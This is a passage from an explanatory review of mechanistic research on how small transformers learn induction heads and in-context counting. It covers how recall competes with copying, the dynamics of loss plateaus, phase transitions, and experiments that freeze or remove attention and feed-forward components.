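2. The first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$.
3. The second attention head spreads its attention over the whole sequence and averages these vectors.
4. The last MLP combines the average with the current state and produces the prediction.

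In symbols, with $\varphi_n$ for the average after n states and $\hat\pi_n$ for the predicted distribution,

$$\varphi_n = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n=\psi(s_n,\varphi_n).$$

Here ψ is the function that the last MLP computes. Gibson and colleagues call the average $\varphi_n$ a *task vector* because it summarises which chain produced the sequence.

The first MLP has to be nonlinear for this to work. Take the sequences "A A A B B B" and "A B A B A B". Each has five pairs of adjacent states, and A comes first in three of them and second in two. If the vector for a pair were just the sum of a vector for its first state and a vector for its second, the two sequences would have the same average, although one repeats states and the other alternates. A nonlinear layer can give the pair "A A" a vector of its own.

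### A memory addressed by context

To test whether the summary selects the chain, the researchers ran a trained model on a sequence from chain A and saved the output of the second attention head. They then ran the model on a sequence from chain B, but replaced that head's output with the saved one. The model predicted from chain A's transition matrix, using the row for the current state of the B sequence. The last MLP thus gets the identity of the chain from the summary and the current state from elsewhere.

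Other measurements agree with this. As training went on, summaries from different chains formed separate clusters, and the information they carried about the chain's identity grew towards the maximum. In models with few enough chains for their width, a linear decoder could recover the chain's identity from the summary well, but it recovered the context's pair frequencies poorly. The summary therefore works more like a label for a known chain than a record of the transitions seen so far.

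The researchers traced the circuit in a model trained on 32 chains. In models trained on 64 and 128 chains, they had to keep many more connections to preserve performance. Replacing the summary still changed the predictions as expected, so the broad mechanism holds, but the simple diagram is incomplete.

In the hand-built model, the feed-forward matrix returns the same bigram probabilities for "h" in every sequence. The last MLP here returns probabilities that depend on both the current state and a summary of the context. Attention produces that summary, which the last MLP then uses to retrieve stored transitions. Both two-token strategies use attention and feed-forward layers, so saying that feed-forward layers store and attention copies is too simple for this task.

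The recall circuit can also learn to count. Gibson and colleagues built a stripped-down version that receives pairs of states directly and averages their vectors into a summary, with no induction head. When they trained it on very many chains, with a summary of about 100 numbers or more, it approached ideal two-token counting. A summary that size has room for the frequency of each of the 100 possible pairs. Similarly, the full transformer could still learn all four strategies when its second attention head was forced to attend uniformly, provided its vectors had about 100 numbers. Reading statistics from the context therefore does not require an induction head, although the standard model, with 64 numbers, learned one.

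### Two thresholds

In these experiments, models formed an induction head only when training included more than about 94 chains, and the change at that threshold was sharp. In 64 runs near the threshold, differing only in their random starting weights, some models formed an induction head early, few formed one later, and the rest had not formed one after 50,000 iterations.

With more than 94 chains, the induction head forms before the feed-forward memory of the chains. Recall could still replace copying later, as in Park and colleagues' experiments. Gibson and colleagues estimate that this replacement stops occurring at about 7,000 chains, beyond which they expect the induction head to persist however long training lasts.

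The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation. After the induction head formed, the training loss took some time to fall below the best possible loss for two-token counting, which a model can beat only by memorising. This time grew roughly as $(7000-K)^{-2}$, where $K$ is the number of chains. Ignoring an offset in the fit, memorisation would take 9 times as long to overtake copying with 5,000 chains as with 1,000, and 144 times as long with 6,500.

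A second estimate comes from checking each chain separately. With more than about 256 chains, models memorised only some of them, and the share fell as the number of chains grew. A straight line through these results reaches zero at about 5,000 chains. The two estimates agree reasonably well, but very slow memorisation is hard to distinguish from none. In settings simpler than Markov chains, *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* also found that the time until memorisation takes over grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. This growth is consistent with a limit on the number of tasks beyond which models never memorise, but it could also occur without one.

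The two thresholds probably have different causes, since limited storage capacity could explain the upper one but not the lower one. The transformer has about 91,000 weights. At the 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter that Nguyen and colleagues measured on random sequences, it could store roughly 45,000 to 91,000 bits. With 94 chains, that allows at least 480 bits per chain, or more than 5 for each of the 90 free probabilities. Each of 7,000 chains would get at most 13 bits, hardly enough to describe a single row of its transition matrix.

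Turning a chain's identity into its transition probabilities seems to limit the stripped-down model's capacity more than identifying the chain does. Adding a hidden layer to the MLP that encodes pairs made almost no difference to how many chains the model could usefully memorise, but removing one of the two hidden layers from the MLP that decodes the summary cut the number about tenfold. A larger summary also raised the number steeply. The last MLP of the full transformer has only one hidden layer, so the stripped-down model is better evidence for where the bottleneck is than for the figure of 7,000.

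### Slowing one circuit and speeding up the other

If the lower threshold comes from a race between the two circuits, changing the speed of either should move it. Gibson and colleagues slowed the induction circuit by dividing the gradient on the first head's attention to the previous state by ten, while leaving the attention weights' effect on predictions unchanged. They trained for ten times as long to allow for the slower learning, and the threshold roughly doubled.

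This is strong evidence for a race, because the architecture, data and storage capacity all stayed the same. The intervention was also fairly specific. One-token recall, which competes with copying early on, does not need attention to the previous state, and memorisation with few chains continued at its usual speed.

To speed up memorisation, they gave the last MLP a learned vector for the true chain of each sequence. The model no longer had to infer the chain from the context, and the threshold rose about tenfold. Copying with many chains still formed at its normal speed. However, this is a less clean test of timing because the vector also makes recall more accurate by identifying the chain from the first state onwards, when an ordinary model has almost no evidence. The tenfold rise may therefore reflect more accurate recall as well as faster memorisation.

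### Why a run ends up with one strategy or the other

Nguyen and Reddy's equations explain how memorisation can delay copying by removing the error that trains it. Gibson and colleagues add an argument about how a network weights two competing circuits. Suppose the probability it gives to the correct next state is a mixture,

$$\hat\pi=\vartheta\,\hat\pi_{\text{copy}}+(1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_{\text{recall}},$$

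where the gate ϑ is a learned weight between zero and one. Gradient descent on the loss $-\ln\hat\pi$ changes the gate at a rate proportional to

$$\frac{\hat\pi_{\text{copy}}-\hat\pi_{\text{recall}}}{\hat\pi},$$

so the gate moves towards whichever circuit currently predicts better. The gate also multiplies the gradient that trains the copying circuit, while 1 − ϑ multiplies the gradient for recall. An early lead therefore feeds on itself.

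Suppose recall gives the correct state a probability of 0.2 and copying gives it 0.1. With equal weights, the copying circuit gets a third of the training signal it would get by itself. If the gate then falls to 0.1, it gets about a twentieth. Provided the gate learns faster than the circuits do, a small early difference can decide the outcome, even if the losing circuit would eventually have predicted better. Because the induction head forms abruptly, it either becomes useful before the gate turns against it or hardly develops at all. (The researchers explain the abruptness itself with a separate attention-only model.)

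The argument implies that recall's dominance is more lasting than copying's. If copying dominates early, recall still receives a little gradient and can eventually predict the training chains better, so it may take over. If recall dominates and the model goes on to learn two-token recall, copying can no longer improve predictions on those chains. This explains why induction heads can disappear above the lower threshold but do not appear late below it.

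The gate is a simplification, because the network adds logits instead of mixing probabilities, and the circuit tracing did not find a separate component that acts as a gate. The results of the two perturbations support the idea that the circuits compete, but they would be much the same if memorisation slowed copying only by reducing the shared error.

### How far this carries over to text

Each sequence in these experiments comes from a single chain, so one average can describe the whole sequence. A page of text may mix narration, dialogue and quotation, each with different statistics. Language models also use summaries of this kind, such as task vectors, but *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that when a prompt combined several tasks, a task vector helped only with the first. An averaged summary may therefore work poorly for looking up stored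 knowledge when the statistics change partway through a text.

The thresholds of 94 and 7,000 have no direct counterpart in text, because text does not come from a known number of unrelated chains. Its sources share most of their grammar and vocabulary. The chains also give an induction head many occurrences to average over, since each of the 10 states appears about 26 times in a sequence of 256, while many words in a text of that length appear only once.

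Large language models can count transitions they have never trained on. Park and colleagues gave three sizes of Llama 3.1, a family of language models from Meta, sequences of digits from random 10-state chains. The models' predictions were better than counting single tokens but worse than counting pairs of tokens, and the larger models did better. Telling the 70-billion-parameter model that the sequence came from a Markov process improved its predictions considerably. The chains were new, so the models could not have recalled them, but the test does not show which circuit did the counting.

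The design also leaves out bigram statistics that hold across contexts. In English, "of" is often followed by "the" whatever the subject, and a feed-forward layer can learn this without any summary of the context. The average of many random chains contains almost no such regularities. Slowing or speeding up these circuits therefore shows how copying competes with a memory of particular chains, but not whether learning common bigrams early would delay or help copying.

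## Does the sharp drop need a feed-forward memory?

In the bigram task, the feed-forward layer learns the global statistics early, and the loss drops sharply later, when copying appears. The early learning might cause the sharp drop, because once the layer can predict the tokens that follow the global statistics, copying is the only large improvement left. But attention might produce the same drop without a feed-forward memory. Experiments on models with no feed-forward layer, and on tasks with no fixed statistics to store, can distinguish these explanations.

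### A new chain for every sequence

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) used both controls at once in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. Their transformer had two attention layers, no feed-forward layers and vectors of only 16 numbers. Each training sequence of 100 states came from a new Markov chain, usually with two or three possible states. Because no chain recurred, there was nothing to memorise, and a table of global bigrams would not have helped.

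Training still went through stages. The model's predictions were uniform at first. The loss then fell quickly to the level of one-token counting, barely moved for a long time, and finally dropped to nearly the best possible value, which two-token counting reaches. On the plateau, the model's predictions, and not just its loss, were close to those of one-token counting. By the end of training, the attention patterns of the two layers matched the induction circuit. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages, although the drop came at different times.

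Single-layer transformers never learned more than one-token counting, even when Edelman and colleagues trained them eight times longer. Adding an MLP made no difference. The sharp drop on this task depends on a second attention layer.

An attention-only model with three heads per layer showed several drops in one run on a harder version of the task, where each state depended on the two before it. The model first made uniform predictions, then counted single tokens, then pairs, then triples, with plateaus between the stages.

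### Does one-token counting delay copying?

On the plateau, the model already uses one-token counting, which might help or hinder learning the better strategy. Edelman and colleagues investigated this with two-state chains, varying how well the frequencies of single states predicted the next state. At one extreme, the next state hardly depended on the current one, so one-token counting was almost optimal. At the other, the chains were nearly *balanced*, with both states about equally common, so one-token counting was hardly better than guessing. They tested all the models on ordinary random chains. Models trained on nearly balanced chains learned much faster and had no long plateau.

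This suggests that one-token counting delays copying, but balanced chains also make copying more valuable. The table gives the average loss, in nats, that each strategy would reach with an unlimited context.

| Strategy | Ordinary random chains | Balanced chains |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| One-token counting | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Two-token counting | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Moving from one-token to two-token counting lowers the loss by 0.08 nats on ordinary chains and 0.19 on balanced ones. Some of the faster learning may therefore come from a stronger training signal for copying rather than from the absence of a competing strategy.

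Edelman and colleagues provide more direct support for the delay with a gradient calculation in a minimal model without a softmax. The model's first layer is a list of weights $v_1, v_2, v_3, \dots$ on the current token, one token back, two tokens back and so on. Its second layer is a matrix that compares states. Two-token counting needs all the weight on $v_2$ and a second layer that matches identical states, while one-token counting needs all the weight on $v_1$ and a second layer that treats all states alike, as it does at the start.

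On ordinary chains, the first gradient step raises $v_1$ the most and the later weights by gradually smaller amounts, which pulls the model towards one-token counting. On balanced chains, this strong bias towards $v_1$ disappears. But the minimal model spent little or no time at the one-token solution when trained on ordinary chains, so the pull may be too weak to explain the long plateau in the full transformer.

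One-token counting is a simple strategy in the attention layers that competes with copying. If it does delay copying, then such a delay doesn't require a feed-forward memory.

### Two growing quantities

Gibson and colleagues used a simplified version of their transformer to work out how long the plateau lasts and why it ends abruptly. They removed both MLPs, required the model to treat all ten states alike, and drew new chains throughout training. The simplified model had eight adjustable numbers and a set of weights for relative position.

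The reduced model also got stuck at one-token counting and then improved abruptly. Only two quantities changed much in the attention layers during this transition. One is δ, the strength with which the first layer attends to the previous state. The other is β, the strength with which the second layer matches the current state against what the first layer has written. Writing $A_{ts}$ for the attention that position t pays to position s, the two layers are

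$$A^{(1)}_{ts} \propto e^{\delta\,[s=t-1]}, \qquad A^{(2)}_{ts}\propto e^{\beta\, m_{ts}}, \qquad m_{ts}=\sum_{r\le s}A^{(1)}_{sr}\,[z_r=z_t],$$

where a square bracket equals one if the condition inside it holds and zero otherwise. The quantity $m_{ts}$ is the share of position s's first-layer attention that falls on states equal to the current one. When δ and β are both large, the two layers form an induction head. When both are zero, each layer averages over the whole context, which is one-token counting. The reduced model therefore starts with this strategy almost for free. It only has to switch off a path that predicts a repeat of the current state, which it does quickly.

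Near the plateau, the loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L} \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{plateau}} - c_\beta\,\beta - c_\delta\,\delta - c_{\beta\delta}\,\beta\delta .$$

A rough calculation that replaces every sum with its average gives only the last term. The starting point would then be a saddle, where changing either quantity alone does not lower the loss. Making both negative would also lower the loss at first, just as the two strengths in Nguyen and Reddy's model could become negative together. The rough calculation cannot explain why training reliably goes in the positive direction.

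The two small terms $c_\beta$ and $c_\delta$ explain it. The bias towards the previous state exists because random chains are slightly more likely than chance to return to a state after two steps. With ten states, the average probability of a return is 10.8% instead of 10%. The previous state therefore weakly predicts the next one, and attending to it lowers the loss a little. This direct prediction starts the growth of δ, although the finished induction head does not use it.

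The bias towards matching comes from the faint trace of the previous state that even an untrained first layer leaves for the second layer to match, as in Bietti and colleagues' freezing experiment. At position i, the previous state contributes 1/i of the first layer's average. Adding the contributions from all N positions gives the harmonic sum $H_N = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N$, which grows like log N. The early growth rates are

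$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N},\qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt}\approx\frac{F_1}{3N},$$

where I and $F_1$ are positive constants that depend on how the chains are drawn, and $F_1$ is about 0.08 here.

Both quantities therefore grow steadily on the plateau, although the loss hardly changes. The loss then drops sharply because of the softmax. In a context of 1,024 states, raising δ from 0 to 3 increases the attention on the previous state from 0.1% to only 2%, but raising it from 3 to 9 increases that attention to 89%. The gradient on δ also increases as this attention moves away from zero, and a better first layer makes matching more useful. Once β and δ are of order one, they reinforce each other and the circuit forms rapidly.

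Since β grows faster, it sets the formation time. This time is proportional to N/log N when the loss includes only the last prediction, and is about $2N/(\log N)^2$ when the loss includes every position, as in ordinary language-model training. In the second case, doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 states should make the induction head take about 1.65 times as long to form.

Gibson and colleagues tested the theory by redrawing the second-to-last state at random after generating each sequence. This removes the direct benefit of attending to the previous state but leaves the longer-range statistics intact. As predicted, β still grew in proportion to training time, but δ grew only with the square of training time, because δ now depended on β.

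The N/log N law also held in a two-layer transformer with only the first MLP removed. A more standard model followed the corresponding law when trained with plain gradient descent and relative positional encodings. More sophisticated optimisers and positional encodings introduced effects that the theory does not capture, so its formation times apply less generally than its mechanism.

### Three parameters and a quadratic wait

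Muşat and colleagues found a similar result without Markov chains, using a task of N item-label pairs followed by a query. Their model had two attention layers and no MLP. They drew new items, labels and position vectors for every sequence, so again there were no fixed pairs to memorize.

With vectors of D numbers, this model has 28D² weights. Muşat and colleagues prove that if the weights start at zero, training can change them in only 19 independent ways, however large D is. This is because rotating all the items together leaves the data distribution unchanged, and so does rotating all the labels or all the position vectors. The average gradient must therefore have the same symmetries, which rules out almost every pattern of weights.

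Only three of the 19 parameters became large in practice:

- γ makes the output layer return the label that the second attention layer has found;
- β makes the query attend to the label whose stored item matches it;
- α makes each label attend to the item just before it.

Training only these three parameters, with the other 16 held at zero, gave almost the same loss curve with a slightly earlier drop, so the induction head did not need any other part of the network.

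The parameters always emerge in the order γ, β, α, the same end-to-beginning order that Bietti and colleagues saw in their freezing experiment. The output parameter emerges in time proportional to N, so the quadratic growth with context length comes from the other two. Once γ and β have emerged, α has a strong gradient and grows quickly.

These rates also explain why plateaus are more noticeable with long contexts. With ten times as many pairs, the early improvement from γ takes about ten times as long, but the full circuit takes about a hundred times as long to form, so the plateau takes up a larger share of the time before copying appears.

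The difference between N² here and N/log N in the Markov-chain model probably comes from repetition. In the Markov-chain model, each of the ten states occurs about a hundred times in a sequence of 1,024, so many positions contribute to the signal for matching. In the item-label task, only one position holds the answer, and the proof places it at the end of the context, where the first layer's average is most diluted. The proof also assumes orthogonal inputs and allows only the three parameters to change. Text lies between the two tasks, since some words recur often and others occur only once.

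### A jump in the amount of data

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Phase Transitions in Attention* that formation times like those above cannot show whether a steep curve is discontinuous, because a smooth but rapid change would have them too. Their theory borrows the distinction between first-order and second-order transitions from physics. In a *first-order* transition, the best solution jumps from one state to another. In a *second-order* transition, a quantity starts to grow continuously from zero at a definite threshold.

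The theory covers only the copying step of the previous-token head. A model with one attention layer and no feed-forward layer receives a sequence of random tokens and must output the previous token at each position.

Lavie and colleagues calculate which attention pattern is most probable after training on P sequences, assuming a prior that favours small weights. By symmetry, the candidates reduce to mixtures of uniform attention over the sequence and attention to the previous position. Which mixture is most probable depends on how the model turns its scores into attention weights.

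With softmax attention, the best pattern jumps from nearly uniform attention to copying at about 300 training sequences, for sequences of 25 tokens and a vocabulary of five. A rough argument explains the jump. In a long sequence of $L$ tokens, the previous position stands out only once its score reaches about $\ln L$. The prior penalises the square of the score, so the penalty for a clear copying pattern is about $\ln^2 L$. A half-formed pattern is also penalised but hardly improves the predictions. The benefit of a clear pattern grows in proportion to $P/L$, where $P$ is the number of training sequences, so copying becomes the better choice when $P$ is around $L\ln^2 L$.

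In *linear* attention, which has no softmax, the weights are proportional to the scores, so a small change in the scores helps immediately. The theory predicts a second-order transition to uniform attention at about 23 sequences, followed by a gradual shift to copying around 320. The loss falls, levels off and then falls again more slowly, without a jump. This fits the minimal model of Edelman and colleagues, which also had no softmax and hardly any plateau, although the two models differ in other ways.

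Networks trained with Adam, a common optimiser, closely matched the theory for both linear and softmax attention. The comparison for linear attention used only the runs that reached the best solution, while all the softmax runs reached it.

The jump appears as the training set size P increases, with a separate model trained for each value of P. It shows that the best solution can change suddenly as data are added, but not that a single model changes suddenly during training. Lavie and colleagues argue that a first-order transition gives no warning, which would make the appearance of copying unpredictable. Within a single training run, the network's internals may still show early signs of the change. In Gibson and colleagues' reduced model, β and δ grew steadily long before the loss dropped.

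*Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) compared one-layer models on a recall task. Hyena, which uses long convolutions instead of attention, improved smoothly. The attention model's test loss had a sudden bump that resembled the formation of an induction head, but its accuracy hardly changed, so the bump did not mean that the model had learned the task.

### When an attention head stores the fixed rule

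The controls so far removed the fixed statistics altogether. Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, kept a fixed rule but removed the feed-forward layers. Their model has to produce two numbers from a sequence of random numbers $x_1,\dots,x_L$:

$$f^*(X)=\left(\frac{a}{1+a}\,x_{L-2},\;\; \frac{1}{1+a}\,\text{copy}(X)\right).$$

The first output is always the number that appears two positions before the current one. Wang and colleagues call this a 4-gram rule, because it predicts the next token from the last three. The second output is what an induction head would return, and the value of a sets the relative weight of the two.

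One second-layer head, whose attention depends only on position, learns the fixed rule. Another head, whose attention depends only on content, learns to copy. An attention head therefore stores the fixed knowledge. This knowledge is simpler than a bigram table because it specifies only which position to read, not which tokens tend to follow which.

Wang and colleagues train the first layer to completion before the second, so the previous-token head is already in place when the main part of training begins. The second layer then goes through four phases. It learns at least 99% of the fixed rule, measured by the loss, while at least 99% of the copying loss remains. After that comes a plateau, then the sudden emergence of copying, and finally slow convergence. The plateau lasts for a time proportional to

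$$\frac{(1+a)^2\,L\,\ln(1/\sigma)}{w_*^2},$$

where σ is the initial size of the weights and $w_*$ determines how strongly the copying target depends on matching content.

The timescales differ for two reasons. The first is that the two heads' scores depend differently on the weights. The positional head's score is proportional to a single parameter, which can grow at a normal rate from the start. The copying head's score is the product of a query weight and a key weight. If both equal w, the score is proportional to w² and its gradient to w, so a small w grows slowly at first and exponentially afterwards. Reducing the initial w from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the length of the plateau.

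The other cause is that copying accounts for a small share of the initial loss, and this share shrinks further as a or L grows. Raising a from 1 to 3 makes the plateau four times as long.

In that last result, a larger a delays copying only because the formula scales down the copying target. The fixed rule itself does not cause the delay. The two targets are separate outputs with separate losses, and once the first layer is fixed, different weights produce them, so deleting the positional head would not change the growth of the copying head. In a language model, both kinds of knowledge contribute to the same logits, so learning one can change the error that trains the other.

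The plateau's length is proportional to L here, not L² as in Muşat and colleagues' model. This is probably because the first layer is trained, so matching no longer depends on a faint average of earlier tokens.

Wang and colleagues also trained a standard two-layer transformer, including its feed-forward layers, on a collection of Wikipedia articles, with both transformer layers learning together. The weights for position grew first. The query and key weights grew slowly at the start and then roughly exponentially, and the loss left a plateau as they did so. This is consistent with the first cause, but the researchers did not check whether an induction head had formed or what the feed-forward layers had learned by then.

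Transformers can learn in stages without copying that depends on content. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained single-layer transformers on sequences in which each token depends on the previous twelve. These twelve positions form three groups of four, and each group affects the next token through its own fixed matrix. In the solution they describe, a separate attention head reads each group, and its value matrix stores that group's fixed statistics.

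All the heads first attended to the most important group. Later, one head moved to the second group, and then another moved to the third. Each stage added an attention pattern and the matching statistics together, so in this case the model did not learn the fixed statistics before the attention pattern. The stages also appeared in a minimal version of the model without parts such as layer normalisation and residual connections.

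The model learned the groups in three distinct stages when their contributions clearly differed. When they contributed equally, it learned one group first and then the other two together. Training on less data also reduced the number of stages. A sharp sequence of stages can therefore reflect both the architecture and the relative contributions of the patterns in the data.

### What a feed-forward memory could still change

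Attention alone can produce both a plateau and a sharp drop, so the drop does not need a feed-forward memory. A memory could still change the drop's shape and timing.

The simplest effect of a feed-forward memory is to lower the loss plateau before the drop. Suppose that 10% of the characters in a bigram task are trigger outputs that a model could copy, and that the model starts by guessing uniformly among 65 characters, at a loss of 4.17 nats. Suppose also that a good bigram table reduces the loss on the other 90% to 2.5 nats. Without the table, perfect copying lowers the average loss from 4.17 to 3.76. With the table already learned, it lowers the loss from 2.67 to 2.25. The drop is 0.42 nats in both cases, but it removes 10% of the remaining loss without the table and 16% with it, so learning the table early makes the drop stand out more. If the model learned the table and copying at the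 same time, the general decline in loss could hide the drop.

A memory can also make the drop larger or smaller. With five random triggers among 65 characters, the best table gives a very unlikely successor a probability of about 0.1%, since the current character might be a trigger. Before the model can copy, its loss on that successor is 6.7 nats, compared with 4.2 for a uniform guess, so learning to copy produces a larger drop on these tokens. The drop is smaller where the stored statistics already favour the copied token.

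A feed-forward memory could either delay or speed up learning to copy. If it predicts the same tokens as copying, it reduces the error that trains the attention layers, as in Nguyen and Reddy's race. But a model without a feed-forward layer has to store its bigrams elsewhere, often in the value matrices of attention heads. With few heads, this could interfere with learning to copy, and a feed-forward memory might then speed up that learning by storing the bigrams instead.

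## Removing, freezing and swapping components

A feed-forward layer might store global statistics because no other part of a transformer can, or only because it learns them sooner than the other parts do. Training models with components removed or frozen can distinguish these explanations. A component is unnecessary if a model trained without it still solves the task, and it is sufficient, given what the frozen parts supply, if training it alone solves the task. Removing or swapping weights after ordinary training instead shows where that training stored the knowledge.

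### Noisy recall without feed-forward layers

Dropping the last MLP from a model trained on noisy in-context recall leaves an almost clean copying circuit. Chen and colleagues also trained the two-layer model without feed-forward layers, so attention had to learn both the correct token and the generic token τ. In this model, truncating the first layer's output matrix to 5% of its rank, or 12 of 256 directions, improved prediction of the correct token only slightly, much less than dropping a feed-forward layer had. Truncating it to 1% ruined the model. That matrix seems to store both the noise and associations needed for copying.

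To explain how one matrix can hold both, they analyse an idealised value matrix W. Attention has already found the correct character i and passes its embedding $e_i$ to W, which must give i a probability of 1 − α and τ a probability of α. With two characters, orthogonal embeddings of length one and weights that start at zero, the symmetry between the characters leaves only two terms for training to build:

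$$W = \beta_1\,(u_1-u_2)(e_1-e_2)^\top + \beta_2\,(u_1+u_2-2u_\tau)(e_1+e_2)^\top .$$

Each u is an output vector. The first term distinguishes the two characters. The second responds identically to both and sets τ's logit relative to theirs. For the input $e_1$, character 1 gets the logit β₁ + β₂, character 2 gets β₂ − β₁, and τ gets −2β₂.

Character 2 is never the right output for this input, so training keeps widening the gap of 2β₁ between the characters, roughly as the logarithm of training time t. But the odds between the correct character and τ must stay fixed, so β₁ + 3β₂ settles at ln((1 − α)/α). As β₁ grows, β₂ must then become negative, and it approaches −β₁/3.

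The two terms are orthogonal to each other, so they are also the terms of the singular value decomposition. Their strengths are 2β₁ and √12·|β₂|, which approaches 1.15β₁. A rank-one approximation keeps the stronger term, which leaves the logits β₁, −β₁ and 0. With α = 0.3 and β₁ = 3, for example, β₂ is −0.72 and the predictions are:

| | Correct character | Wrong character | Generic token τ |
|---|---|---|---|
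| Full matrix | 70% | 0.2% | 30% |
| Rank-one approximation | 95% | 0.2% | 5% |

The first term must become very strong to rule out the wrong character, and only the second term keeps τ's probability comparable to the correct character's. Deleting the second term therefore removes the noise from the model's answer, even though the training data was always noisy. For α between 0.2 and 0.4, Chen and colleagues prove that the full matrix eventually gives τ a probability of α, while the rank-one version's probability for τ shrinks towards zero as $1/\sqrt{t}$. In their experiments, the result held for any α below 0.4.

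With more than two characters, truncation may not give the clean answer. For N characters, N − 1 directions hold the correct associations and one holds the noise. By the same calculation, the long-run strength of the noise direction is (N − 1)/√(N + 1) times that of a clean one. This ratio is 0.58 for two characters, 1 for three and 7.9 for 65. With four or more characters, long training makes the noise direction the strongest, so truncation would keep it. Chen and colleagues also note that with many tokens the noise may not be in the weakest direction.

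Storing the generic token therefore doesn't require a feed-forward layer, and neither does storing facts. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* proves that a transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer can answer every question in a synthetic recall task if the number of parameters in either layer grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts.

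### Why the feed-forward layer gets there first

When a model has both a feed-forward layer and an attention layer, the feed-forward layer's first gradient is larger. Chen and colleagues calculate one training step for a simplified model with a linear feed-forward matrix beside a single attention layer, both starting at zero.

Every training sequence ends in the trigger, so the feed-forward matrix always receives the same input, and each example that continues with τ strengthens the same association. After one step, the feed-forward matrix's logit for τ exceeds the others by about α times the learning rate. The value matrix receives an average over the whole context, where any one character fills only about 1/N of the positions, so its margin is about N times smaller. The value matrix also needs on the order of N sequences for this margin to stand out from sampling noise, whereas the number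 the feed-forward matrix needs hardly grows with N.

Once the feed-forward matrix predicts τ about as often as τ occurs, little error remains from which the value matrix could learn the same thing. Without a feed-forward layer, the error remains until attention removes it. The outcome also depends on training settings, because a learning rate N times higher for the value matrix would offset its smaller gradient if each step used enough sequences.

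### Training around random weights

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze different parts of a transformer at their random starting values and trained the rest. One version had frozen MLPs, and another had frozen key-query weights but trainable value matrices. A third replaced attention with a fixed random mixture of positions that was the same for every input.

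In the retrieval task, the model sees up to 30 key-value pairs, then one of the keys again, and must output that key's value. The multi-hop task chains such lookups. The model must find what followed the last occurrence of a token, then what followed that token, and so on for up to 16 steps. For memorisation, the models learned 262,144 random pairs, each holding 9 bits because its value was one of 512 possibilities. The last two columns give the loss in nats on Wikipedia articles and on educational web text.

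| Model | Retrieval | Multi-hop | Pairs memorised | Bits per trained parameter | Wikipedia | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 100% | 99.99% | 100% | 2.98 | 2.78 | 3.05 |
| Frozen MLPs | 100% | 99.89% | 19% | 1.13 | – | – |
| Frozen key-query weights | 97.0% | 96.7% | 69% | 2.25 | 3.07 | 3.16 |
| Fixed random mixing | 11.2% | 48.6% | 67% | 2.18 | 3.73 | 4.08 |

Retrieval needs attention that depends on the tokens, but it does not need trained MLPs. The model with fixed mixing did no better than picking a random value from the context, which would be right about 13% of the time. Muşat and colleagues likewise left MLPs out of their copying model as neither necessary nor useful.

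Memorisation shows the opposite pattern, though less clearly. The model with frozen MLPs scored low partly because it had only half as many trained parameters as the full model. But it also stored the fewest bits per trained parameter, so the MLPs were the better place to store the pairs. Learned attention also helps a model memorise, since freezing the key-query weights removed only 8% of the trained parameters but led to 31% fewer memorised pairs. Larger models memorised every pair even with frozen key-query weights or fixed mixing, so learned attention is not essential.

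A frozen MLP still applies a random nonlinear function to its input, and the trained weights around it can learn to use the result. Freezing therefore tests whether a component needs to learn. The models without feed-forward layers test whether those layers are needed at all. The language-modelling comparison leaves out frozen MLPs, so it does not measure how much trained MLPs matter for text.

### An induction head with frozen key-query weights

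The 97% retrieval score is surprising because the key-query matrix is supposed to contain the match that makes an induction head work. Dong and colleagues point out that attention can change through either the key-query weights or the vectors that those weights multiply. With the weights frozen, attention can still change through the vectors.

The hand-built circuit shows how this can work. Let M be the second layer's key-query matrix. When the current token is a, the position after an earlier a gets the score $w_E(a)^\top M\, w_1(a)$, where $w_1(a)$ is the vector that the previous-token head wrote there. Bietti and colleagues fixed $w_1(a)$ at random and trained M to fit it. If M is the random part instead, the first layer's value-output matrix can learn to produce a suitable $w_1(a)$. One solution is for it to equal the transpose of M, so that $w_1(a) = M^\top w_E(a)$ and the score becomes

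$$w_E(a)^\top M M^\top w_E(a) = \lVert M^\top w_E(a)\rVert^2 .$$

This is positive for every token. The score for a position that followed a different token b is the dot product of $M^\top w_E(a)$ and $M^\top w_E(b)$, which is close to zero because a large random matrix keeps nearly orthogonal vectors nearly orthogonal. The match therefore depends on the relation between two matrices, and training either one is enough to produce it.

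The first head also has to attend to the previous token, even though its weights are frozen. Dong and colleagues use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys so that their score depends on the distance between positions. The embeddings can learn a component, shared by all tokens, that produces the highest score at a distance of one when combined with the frozen weights. It is unknown whether training finds exactly these solutions, but the trained model's attention patterns show a previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second.

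Random weights make the circuit less precise. In the retrieval models, each head works in 256 dimensions, so a wrong token typically scores about $1/\sqrt{256}$, or 6%, of a correct match. With more pairs in the context, these errors have more chances to add up. That would fit the finding that, as the number of pairs grew, accuracy fell sooner with frozen key-query weights than in the fully trained model.

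Dong and colleagues also prove that one layer of attention and an MLP can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on earlier inputs, even if the key-query weights stay random. The proof treats the random heads as features that the trained weights can combine. It does not establish how many heads this takes or whether training would find the right combination.

### Old memories under new attention

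In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) had already frozen attention in a language model. They continued training a 160-million-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models, and inserted new passages at regular intervals. They trained only the MLPs in one version, only the attention heads in another and all the weights in a third.

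When each passage appeared once in every 10,000 examples, the version with frozen attention learned to recite about 40 tokens, about 80% as many as the fully trained version. At one appearance in 50,000 examples, neither partly trained version memorised anything. Training the MLPs while keeping the attention patterns learned from ordinary text was evidently enough to store new passages, but only when they were repeated frequently.

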